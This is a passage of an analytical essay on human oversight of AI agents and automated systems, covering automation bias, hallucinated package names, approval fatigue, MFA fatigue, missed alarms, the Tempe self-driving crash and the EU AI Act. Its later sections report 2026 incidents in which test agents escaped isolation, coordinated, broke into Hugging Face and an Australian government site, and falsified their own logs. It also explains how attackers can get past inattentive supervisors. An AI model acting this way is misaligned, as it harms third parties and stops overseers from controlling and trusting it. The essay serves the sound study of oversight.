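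*AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Explanations are therefore often hardest to check for the people who most need them.

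Written reasoning has had better results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 cases. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). A single diagnosis with little or no explanation improved it by 5 points and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither improvement was statistically significant.

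Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice its errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, much the same as the 25–31% they followed with hardly any explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for single diagnoses). The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but not in the subset of cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong. That subset leaves out many cases where advice could make a difference, so the question is still open.

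The ranked lists did worst. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it 63–80% of the time. Perhaps a list with a short reason for each entry looks as if someone has already weighed the alternatives. However, the errors in the three formats were on different cases, and some cases may have been more misleading than others.

Direct answers may also do harm later. Spatola reports from his own research that help designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, was associated with greater reliance over time. When the system then gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. His article does not give the size of the effect, and people may have stopped looking for errors rather than lost the skill to detect them. If the finding holds up, an organisation that chooses its AI tools by how much time they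 save in the first month could be choosing the ones that most weaken its human supervision.

### Recommended packages that do not exist

Uncritical reliance on AI output becomes a security problem when an outsider can exploit the AI's mistakes. For example, programmers build on *packages*, pieces of code that others have published in public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. The installation then fails, which wastes a minute or two. But a stranger can register the invented name, and a developer who later follows the same recommendation will install the stranger's code. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

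Spracklen and colleagues studied invented package names in a paper presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeats the measurement with five newer models and 199,840 pieces of generated code. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist, and 2.2–3.4% of the outputs contained an invented name. Commercial models invented names about as often in 2024. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, used to invent names more often than commercial models but no longer do.

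A developer who asks for code 100 times can expect two or three answers that include an invented package. Five models all produced the same 104 invented names, so developers who use different models can receive the same false recommendation.

Few of these names seem to lead to harm at present. Only about 1% were registered within six months. The researchers had accidentally left their own list of names public for that long, but the names on it were registered no more often than the others. However, at least 23 of the suggested names had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed, and someone registered another with malware after the researchers ran the models. This does not prove that attackers chose names because models suggest them, since an attacker and a model can produce the same plausible name independently.

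The low rate makes these failures easy to miss. A developer who has seen a dozen installations fail because the name was invented learns to treat invented names as a nuisance and has little reason to think of them as a danger.

A developer who understood what the code needed could stop the harm at two points. When reading the answer, they might notice an unfamiliar package and realise that the language's built-in functions would do the job. Before installing the package, they could check who publishes it, how long it has existed and whether the documentation of a project they trust refers to it. Checking only that the package exists is not enough, because it does exist once an attacker has registered its name. The installation then succeeds, and someone who judges by results will take that as confirmation. An approval prompt that shows only the installation command gives them no further information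 about the package.

A package's name is an unreliable clue to whether the AI invented it. Python code that loads `yaml`, for example, needs a package called `PyYAML`. Mismatches like this misled the researchers too, and 26 names they had earlier listed as invented turned out to be the correct way to load packages with different names. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts over-rely on AI particularly when they work slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced developer uses an unfamiliar programming language. That developer can follow the code's logic and still not know which packages people normally use.

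### Insecure code that works

A developer can at least look up a package. Insecure code is often harder to recognise because the fault is something missing.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a page where a shop's customers can download their invoices. The agent writes code that takes an invoice number, finds the invoice and sends it. It also writes a test in which a customer requests an invoice and receives it. The test passes, and the agent correctly reports that customers can now download their invoices. But the code never checks whether the invoice belongs to the person asking, so any customer can see other customers' names, addresses and purchases.

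AI-written code can lack a necessary line and still be tidy, pass its test and come with an accurate summary. A reviewer who judges by these signs has no reason to object. Even reading every line may not reveal the omission, because each line present does what it appears to do. A missing line is probably among the hardest problems to spot in code that looks plausible.

A developer who understood the task would ask who is allowed to see an invoice. If they asked before the agent started, they would include the rule in the instructions. If they asked when the tests were ready, they would add a second test, in which one customer requests another's invoice and the system has to refuse. A reviewer who asked the same question would look for the permission check and find it missing. They would need to understand what the code must prevent as well as what it must do, but not how every line works.

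If nobody asks, ordinary use is unlikely to reveal the fault. Customers get their invoices and have nothing to complain about, so developers have no reason to reverse the change. In figures on reversed changes, like those of He and colleagues, the change would count as a success until someone exploited the fault or went looking for it.

Even before AI systems could write code, developers merged changes they only partly understood. But when a colleague had written the code, the reviewer could ask why a check was missing, and the question might have been enough to make the colleague notice the mistake. An agent can answer the same question fluently, but a reviewer who does not understand the code can judge that answer no better than the code itself.

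## How do attackers benefit when supervisors stop paying attention?

An attacker can choose the moment, the person and the form of a dangerous action, and has every reason to pick those that supervisors are most likely to miss. Supervisors will therefore probably catch a smaller share of attacks than their average hit rate suggests. That average is a fair guide to how many accidents they will catch, because an accident, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong folder, might happen at any point in a session.

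Suppose a supervisor catches 90% of dangerous actions during the first seven hours of a shift but only 20% in the eighth. About 19% of accidents get through if they are spread evenly over the shift, but 80% of attacks get through if the attacker waits for the last hour. The supervisor's average catch rate of 81% is accurate for evenly spread accidents but overstates the protection against an attacker who knows the pattern.

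Making an AI system more reliable can also leave an organisation with fewer accidents but less protection against attack. In the earlier calculation, making failures 100 times rarer left fewer of them to miss but lowered the supervisor's hit rate from about 89% to about 28%. An attack that looked like one of those failures would therefore get past the supervisor about 72% of the time, up from about 11%.

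### Repeated attempts

An attacker may also need to get several dangerous commands past a supervisor. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% late in one. If an attack takes ten such commands, and each is caught independently at these rates, the chance that all ten pass is about 16% (0.83¹⁰) early in a session and about 60% (0.95¹⁰) late in one.

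However, attempts on the same person may not be independent. If 17% of people read every prompt and the rest read none, ten attempts on one randomly chosen person would all pass 83% of the time, because someone who misses the first dangerous action will also miss the other nine. Ten attempts on ten different people would still all pass only 16% of the time.

Many attackers need only one success. If a refusal has no consequences for them, even an excellent supervisor may not stop them. A supervisor who refuses 99% of malicious requests has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of approving at least one in 100 attempts.

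### When inspection deters an attack

Inspection can prevent attacks without catching them if it makes them a bad bet. Let G be what an attacker gains from an attack that nobody notices, and L what the attacker loses when caught. If q is the share of actions that a supervisor inspects and d is the chance that an inspection detects an attack, the attacker's expected profit is

(1 − q × d) × G − q × d × L

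This is negative, and a calculating attacker is deterred, only if

q × d > G ÷ (G + L)

For example, a dishonest contractor might gain $50,000 from stealing data and lose $200,000 in income and legal penalties if caught. The theft has a negative expected return only if the chance of detection exceeds 50,000 ÷ 250,000, or 20%. A supervisor who glances at every action and detects 17% of attacks falls short of this threshold. One who carefully inspects a random 30% of actions and detects 80% of the attacks among them catches 24% of all attacks, provided that the contractor cannot predict which actions will be inspected.

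Under the formula, attackers who have little to lose are harder to deter. Someone who anonymously plants instructions on a web page may lose only a few hours' work if a supervisor blocks the result. If L is $1,000 in the example, the threshold rises to 0.98, far above any human detection rate in the experiments on agents. Inspection will not deter attackers in that case, so it has to stop the attack itself.

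Even a large L does not deter everyone. The teenager who hacked Uber in 2022 was already on police bail for earlier offences, Insurance Journal (2023) reported from his London trial.

### Login requests that never stop

That attack began with an approval prompt. Many companies use *multifactor authentication* (MFA), which requires proof of identity besides a password. Often this is a request on the user's phone, and one tap on "approve" completes the login.

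Uber's *Security update* (2022) explains that the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then got into several employees' accounts and, through them, internal tools including the messaging system Slack.

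The attacker downloaded internal messages and some invoice information. Uber found no sign of access to the databases that hold customers' card numbers or trip histories. Prosecutors later put the damage at nearly $3 million.

In its account of the breach, Uber mentions only repeated requests and does not say the contractor was tired, though people often cite the case as an example of fatigue. Dark Reading, a security news site, adds that the attacker posed as tech support on WhatsApp and told the contractor to accept the request. The repeated requests may have made that message more believable, since someone receiving many unexplained requests has good reason to want help from tech support.

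The following month, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published advice on such attacks. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) calls the method "MFA fatigue" and explains that an attacker with a stolen password can generate hundreds of approval requests in a short time. The user may approve one by accident, out of annoyance, or because they assume it is genuine. Only annoyance is fatigue in the ordinary sense, but all three become more likely as requests multiply.

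CISA's first recommendation is *phishing-resistant* authentication, such as a physical security key that works only with the genuine site. A careless tap on a phone is then not enough to let an attacker in. For organisations that cannot adopt this yet, CISA recommends *number matching*, in which the user types a number from the login screen into the phone app. A user who did not start the login cannot see the number, so sending more requests gains the attacker little. Number matching offers less protection against a convincing impostor who gives the user the number, and CISA treats it as an interim measure.

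CISA also advises organisations to investigate refused requests. A request normally appears only after someone has entered the right password, so a refusal may mean that the password has been stolen. An attacker who can make 100 attempts against a supervisor who refuses 99% of requests will probably succeed, but if the first refusal leads the security team to change the password, the chance of success is about 1%.

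An unexpected login request is suspicious because the user did not try to log in. A developer supervising an agent lacks this clue, because they started the session and expect prompts from it. They have to understand a proposed action to recognise that it is dangerous. The organisation also learns less from a refused proposal than from a refused login request, since developers often refuse proposals just because they want the work done differently.

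### Alarms that nobody acts on

The attackers who breached Target, a large American retailer, in 2013 benefited because people did not act, whereas the Uber attacker got in through a person's action. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports and analyses by security companies. The attackers stole a refrigeration contractor's login details, entered Target's network and installed software on its tills that copied customers' card data.

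On 30 November the attackers reportedly also installed software to send the data out of the company. Target's intrusion detection system raised an urgent alert, and another when the attackers updated the software over the next few days. Antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The security team did not react, and had not allowed the detection system to delete the malicious software automatically. Data began to leave on 2 December, but Target's officials testified that they did not know about the breach until the Department of Justice contacted them on 12 December.

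The thieves took details of about 40 million payment cards and the names, addresses and other personal information of up to 70 million customers. Because the first alerts came before any data left the network, a prompt response could probably have prevented much of the loss.

A common explanation is that the team had seen too many false alarms to take these alerts seriously. The events fit that explanation but do not prove it, because a team might also ignore an alert if nobody is clearly responsible for it or if its wording does not convey what is at stake. If false alarms were the cause, the team's habit would be understandable, since dismissing an alert is nearly always right when few alerts are real.

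A similar problem affected customers of 3CX, a maker of business phone software, in March 2023. Attackers had hidden malicious code in genuine versions of the company's desktop application. When security software began to flag the application, some customers assumed the warnings were false alarms. This was reasonable at first, since they trusted the supplier and security software does sometimes flag legitimate updates, but it gave the attackers about a week between the first warnings and public confirmation of the attack.

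### When the display itself is false

Staff at Target could have read the alerts, but operators at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, had no comparable warning when a computer worm called Stuxnet interfered with their centrifuges. The worm, discovered in 2010, damaged the machines while making the control system display normal readings. Outside analysts have estimated that the plant lost about 1,000 centrifuges.

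Even with more rest, fewer alarms or greater motivation, the operators would still have seen false readings. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they lacked access to the relevant knowledge, however good their self-control. They could have learned the truth only from a source the worm did not control, such as an independent sensor or an inspection of the machines. A supervisor who relies on an agent's own summary is in a similar position if an attacker controls the agent.

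Inattention and deception also reinforce each other. An attacker who expects only a glance from the supervisor needs only a plausible sentence, rather than the convincing false display that a close inspection would require.

### Security monitoring as a vigilance task

Security teams spend much of their time deciding which computer alerts are real, in conditions much like those that made people miss signals on Mackworth's clock. *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 24 volunteers at a US Air Force laboratory. They watched a scrolling list of network addresses for 40 minutes and pressed a key whenever a new entry matched one already on the screen. The list updated 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of updates contained a match.

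| Share of matches detected | Matches in 5% of updates | Matches in 20% of updates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 updates a minute | 88.5% | 89.1% |
| 16 updates a minute | 55.7% | 77.2% |

With the fast display, people missed nearly twice as many matches when matches were rare as when they were common, but rarity made almost no difference with the slow display. Only six people worked under each condition, and the interaction between speed and rarity fell just short of statistical significance, so the exact pattern is uncertain, though the effect of speed was much clearer.

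Average detection stayed at about 80% for the first 30 minutes and then fell to 69%, but people who had the fast display and frequent matches did as well at the end as at the start. Sawyer and colleagues suggest 30-minute shifts, but a single experiment of this size is weak evidence for a precise limit.

Conditions at work are probably worse in two respects. Real attacks make up far less than 5% of what security staff see, and staff who pass suspicious cases to another team often never learn whether they were right. But professionals know the network they are defending and can investigate an alert for longer than the three seconds participants had.

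Sawyer and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could create large numbers of harmless alerts, which would make real ones rarer and the job busier, so people would be more likely to miss an attack. This is a hypothesis, and their experiment involved no attacker.

Sawyer and colleagues consider an attack that floods a supervisor with alerts a person can quickly recognise as harmless. A supervisor who used the evidence perfectly would set these aside and judge the remaining alerts exactly as before. The attack would work only if the extra volume exhausted people or led them to expect nothing serious, and research on rare targets makes this plausible. A sudden flood of alerts is also conspicuous, and a security team might treat it as a warning.

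### Approval fatigue as a security weakness

Security specialists now treat the attention of an agent's supervisor as something an attacker can exploit. Anthropic and Perplexity both described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their submissions to a US government consultation on agent security. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) discuss these submissions in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety. Both companies sell AI agents and have a commercial interest in interrupting users less, but the experiments on approval prompts support their claim.

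Bengio and colleagues also cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates two kinds of attack on supervisors. One would be designed to cause approval fatigue, much like the repeated login requests at Uber. The other, which could work even on a well-rested supervisor, would present a harmless-looking summary of a dangerous action and rely on automation bias to get the action approved.

Not all the evidence points to declining oversight. In Anthropic's measurements of how people use agents, experienced users let more actions run without approval but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have shifted their attention from routine approval prompts to moments when something looks wrong. That could be a sensible way to catch accidents, which often cause visible problems. It offers less protection against an attack that looks like ordinary work, or one that takes a single action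 and finishes before anyone can interrupt.

The problem grows when one person supervises many agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term *oversight saturation* for the point at which agents produce more activity than people can review. They warn that an organisation can be in this state for some time before any particular failure gets through, so a clean record is not good evidence that supervision works.

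As a rough calculation, suppose a prompt takes 20 seconds to read properly, so a supervisor who does nothing else can read 180 an hour. Five agents that each send 20 prompts an hour send 100 in total, and the supervisor can read them all. Twenty agents send 400, and the supervisor can read at most 45% of them. If careful reading detects 80% of attacks, the chance of catching an attack falls from 80% to at most 36%, even though the supervisor is as skilled and alert as before. In practice, the supervisor may skim all 400 instead, and the effect on detection is harder to predict.

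Reid and colleagues describe oversight saturation as a failure that occurs without an attacker, but an outsider could add to supervisors' load wherever agents respond to material from the public. For example, an agent that handles customer complaints has more to do when more complaints arrive, and the organisation cannot ignore them to save its supervisors time.

Using several agents can also hide where a request came from. Reid and colleagues describe a *confused deputy*, an agent that uses its permissions on behalf of another agent that lacks them. Suppose an attacker's email misleads the agent that reads incoming messages into asking a second agent to export customer records. A supervisor may see only a request from the second agent, which exports records every day. The supervisor would have to trace the request back through both agents to find the email, and busy people are unlikely to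 do that for a familiar action.

### From experiments to real attacks

The argument that attackers could exploit lapses in supervisors' attention rests mainly on attacks against login systems and on experiments. The closest experimental evidence is Li and colleagues' study, in which few people using compromised agents noticed an attack. Neither Bengio and colleagues' discussion of human oversight nor Reid and colleagues' account of saturation describes a real attack on an AI agent that succeeded because its supervisor was tired or overloaded.

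Such an attack would be hard to identify afterwards. The agent's log would record that an authorised person approved the action, but not whether that person had read the prompt. Investigators might attribute the loss to the planted instructions or to excessive permissions, which are easier to establish than a lapse of attention. Even though Uber published its account within days, it is unclear how much fatigue contributed.

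Attackers may also have had little need to exploit tired supervisors. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, so a malicious action in those sessions may never trigger a request for approval. If organisations stop users from turning these checks off, attacks that exploit supervisors' inattention could become more common.

### Does the attacker need to know who is tired?

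A sceptic could object that attackers rarely know when a supervisor is tired. They usually cannot see the supervisor, or tell how long the shift has lasted or how many prompts the supervisor has already answered. Prompt injection gives attackers even less control over timing, because instructions on a web page do nothing until somebody's agent reads them. Such an attack reaches the supervisor at a more or less random moment, as an accident would.

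Good timing helps an attacker more when people supervise well the rest of the time. Among Anthropic's testers, 86% approved the dangerous command overall and about 95% did so late in a session, so an attacker who could wait until late in a session would gain only about nine percentage points. For the supervisor with one bad hour, knowing which hour it is raises the attacker's chance of success from 19% to 80%. Keeping shifts and workloads secret is therefore most useful to organisations whose supervision is usually good.

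Attackers can sometimes guess when they are less likely to be noticed, without observing anyone. The software that removed Target's data sent it between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably so that the transfers would be less noticeable during busy shopping hours. The thieves could predict those hours without knowing whether any particular analyst was tired.

Attackers can also cause the lapse in attention themselves, as they did at Uber with repeated login requests. An attacker who can't influence the timing still chooses what the action looks like. A dangerous command that resembles a routine one may be approved even in the first minute of a session, when the supervisor is rested and reading every prompt.

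## What happens when supervision fails, and who is held responsible?

Supervision can fail without an attacker to exploit it. In one of the best-documented cases, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems, and some breaches went unnoticed for weeks.

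### The test-car death in Tempe

The car belonged to Uber's self-driving division. Uber required its driver to watch the road, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the driver. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

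| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives itself at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead but never identifies her as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, which brings Herzberg into an attentive driver's normal view | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back its braking for one second | Still looking down |
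| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer away |

Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

While the car was moving on public roads, the driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. In the last three minutes of the trip, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data did not support this.

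The NTSB ruled out fatigue and called the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency. A vigilance decrement is also an unlikely explanation, because the show started before the car reached a public road and her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came only about 15 minutes into the drive. Complacency fits better, because she had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. But one case can't establish whether she would have kept her eyes on the road in a less reliable car.

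Uber had also removed several other protections. Until the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, each test car carried a second person who recorded unusual events. Uber then gave that job to the driver as well, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB points out that a second person could have spotted the danger or reminded the driver of her duties.

The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off because its radar could interfere with Uber's. In simulations by Volvo, the car's maker, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber's software delayed hard braking for a second in case of a false alarm, leaving the driver to act if the danger was real.

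Uber could have checked whether its drivers were paying attention, since every test car had a camera pointed at the driver. But supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It therefore knew that some drivers used their phones, but these checks couldn't show how many. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance award a few months earlier.

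### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured hacking ability and was supposed to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, describes several earlier signs that the isolation was failing.

| Date (2026) | What could be seen | Response |
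|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent communicates with other agents and gains internet access it should not have | An internal team observes it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious activity in the research network | Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A shared service has failed, and agents turn out to have taken control of it | Staff take it offline, block the weaknesses they have found and resume hacking tests on 7 July |
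| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face | OpenAI's timeline lists no alert |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff stop the test and find the link to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". This description is fair, but it covers several different mistakes.

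Staff investigated the alert on 27 June and correctly identified its source, but they let the test continue, which turned out to be the wrong decision. OpenAI does not explain why they made it. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working.

In early July the main problem was that information did not reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. They did not know that agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered, although another team had seen some of this in May. Staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing two days later, apparently believing the environment was isolated again, but agents reached the internet the next day.

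OpenAI also monitored the written reasoning of agents in research tests much less than that of agents its staff used for coding. It now says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed this monitoring after learning what the agents had done, and the claim leaves out how many false alarms staff would have to handle. The alert that finally started the investigation came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, and it concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems.

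Neither OpenAI's account nor the outside investigation attributes the incident to a tired or inattentive person, so it would be wrong to call it a vigilance failure. But the outside investigation, carried out by staff of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, did not examine how OpenAI responded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered what the agents did within a period that OpenAI chose. The public record of what people at OpenAI knew and decided therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

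The investigation shows that a person reading along could have achieved little. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, each so long that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Reading logs afterwards is also less useful if agents can alter them. Some of the agents under investigation had tampered with their own records, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

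The agents obtained passwords and other credentials from Hugging Face and downloaded four of its private code repositories. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was not affected. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage.

### Breaches that nobody noticed

On 18 June 2026, another OpenAI agent gained access to non-public parts of a statistics website run by Services Australia, which administers the national health insurance scheme, Medicare. The agent's task in a test was to research public spending on medicines, and it got around the site's restrictions when it could not obtain some of the information, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but no individual's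 private data.

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing past tests in the wake of the Hugging Face incident. It took another 30 days to inform Services Australia, which it did by emailing a public mailbox.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without that email. OpenAI, which ran the agent, had missed the breach for weeks, and the agency responsible for the website might never have noticed it.

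Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. The monitoring had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This suggests that the main fault in June was a lack of monitoring. OpenAI knew about the breach by 11 August, so the month-long delay in disclosing it after that was a separate failure. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone.

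Finding such breaches afterwards is expensive. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents.

Anthropic has had similar breaches. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests were misconfigured, which suggests that someone wrongly believed the models could not reach real systems, but does not show whether anyone was supposed to be watching them. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Sydney hearing that, after the Hugging Face incident, the company also searched hundreds of millions of records for breaches of Australian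 government websites and found none.

More rest or shorter shifts would probably have made little difference in the Australian case, because nothing alerted anyone to the breach. The driver in Tempe, by contrast, could have noticed the danger just by looking up.

### Who took the blame?

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk. The agency investigates accidents to prevent more of them and does not decide legal liability.

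Only the driver faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest a technology can protect it by absorbing the blame for a failure over which they had little control, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Its operators took much of the blame, although the control room had given them a misleading indication that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

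The Tempe case only partly fits this description. The driver had a clear view, a working brake and enough time to use it, and she was breaking a rule Uber taught during training. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, she had the power to intervene and access to the relevant knowledge, so calling her merely a scapegoat would ignore what she could have done.

The driver's guilt does not reduce Uber's responsibility, since several parties can each be fully responsible for the same death. Uber's decisions affected every car in its fleet, and after catching 18 drivers using their phones, it could foresee that others would. Punishing one driver may make others more careful, but only Uber could put a second person back in the car and restore the emergency braking.

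A defender of the prosecution could reply that criminal law has to identify someone whose own conduct caused the harm, while many people at Uber each had a small part in the decisions that contributed to it. This may well explain why only the driver faced charges. It also means a company can lower its legal exposure by spreading decisions widely and leaving one person at the controls.

Most criticism of the agent incidents has been directed at OpenAI as a company. Its technical report names no individual responder, and a senior executive apologised in Sydney. The Australian government has set up a taskforce that will consider, among other things, whether a crime occurred. A crime could be hard to establish, because offences of unauthorised computer access usually depend on what a person intended or knew, and OpenAI says its models acted in ways it did not intend.

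People who use agents at work are closer to the position Elish describes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, because AI products tell them to check for mistakes but give them almost no means to do so well. If a developer approves `python3 setup.py` and the script deletes a customer's data, the log links the approval to that developer. The agent's maker can cite its warning, and the employer can cite the approval, even if neither gave the developer a realistic way to judge the script.

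### Can oversight make a flawed system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concludes that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require, as much of the research on automation suggests. He also concludes that the policies create a false sense of security. They allow agencies to adopt faulty algorithms because a human will supposedly catch the errors, and they help both the agencies and their suppliers avoid accountability when nobody does.

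Suppose an algorithm wrongly rejects 5% of valid benefit claims, and the agency would accept an error rate of 1%. A reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong rejections brings the error rate down to 1%, but one who catches only 20% leaves it at 4%. Both arrangements would satisfy a policy that requires only that a person review the decisions.

Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. The NTSB made a similar recommendation after the Tempe crash. It wanted Arizona to require any company testing self-driving cars to submit an application that included a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, and to have experts evaluate the application before granting a permit. Arizona had no such process at the time of the crash and still had none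 when the NTSB finished its investigation 20 months later.

One objection to Green is that imperfect oversight still catches some errors. In Yan's experiment, for example, people who approved actions one by one stopped more than half of the excessive ones. This is consistent with Green's argument, because he objects to relying on reviewers without evidence, and an agency that had measured its reviewers' catch rate could take that rate into account.

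Another objection is that a flawed system with an imperfect supervisor may still do better than a person working alone. The physicians who used CORA became more accurate despite its errors. That is a good reason to use such a system, but the improvement has to be shown by measuring how well the person and the system perform together, since a physician's presence alone would not have justified using CORA.

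Human review can also have value beyond catching errors. Someone who has lost a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person with the authority to change the decision. Green's criticism applies least to this reason for oversight, because the reviewer doesn't have to spot rare failures among routine cases. But the reviewer needs enough time to listen, which an agency that adopts an algorithm to save money may be reluctant to provide.

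Green's proposal could also become a formality. An agency might submit a favourable study of well-rested reviewers and then give its own staff three times as many cases. To prevent this, someone would have to keep measuring reviewers' performance on the job after the system was approved.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its oversight duties on organisations and not on individual supervisors. Article 14 applies to *providers*, which develop a high-risk AI system or market it under their own name. They have to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to:

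- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26 applies to *deployers*, the organisations that use such a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in that role. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

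These duties cover supervisors' power and knowledge quite well but barely address their attention. Neither article limits how long someone may monitor a system or how many decisions they may have to review, and neither sets a minimum share of failures that supervisors must catch. The "support" in Article 26 might include enough time and a manageable workload, but the Act does not specify this.

The clause on automation bias also requires less than it may seem to, because awareness of a bias does not necessarily protect against it. Wrong advice misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial despite their training. A provider might display a warning that the system can make mistakes and claim that this is enough to comply. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether such a warning enables people to oversee a system "effectively".

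Article 14 requires a second person only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. Two people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This is stronger protection than Uber's single driver provided, but if both people see the system's answer first, automation bias could lead them to make the same mistake.

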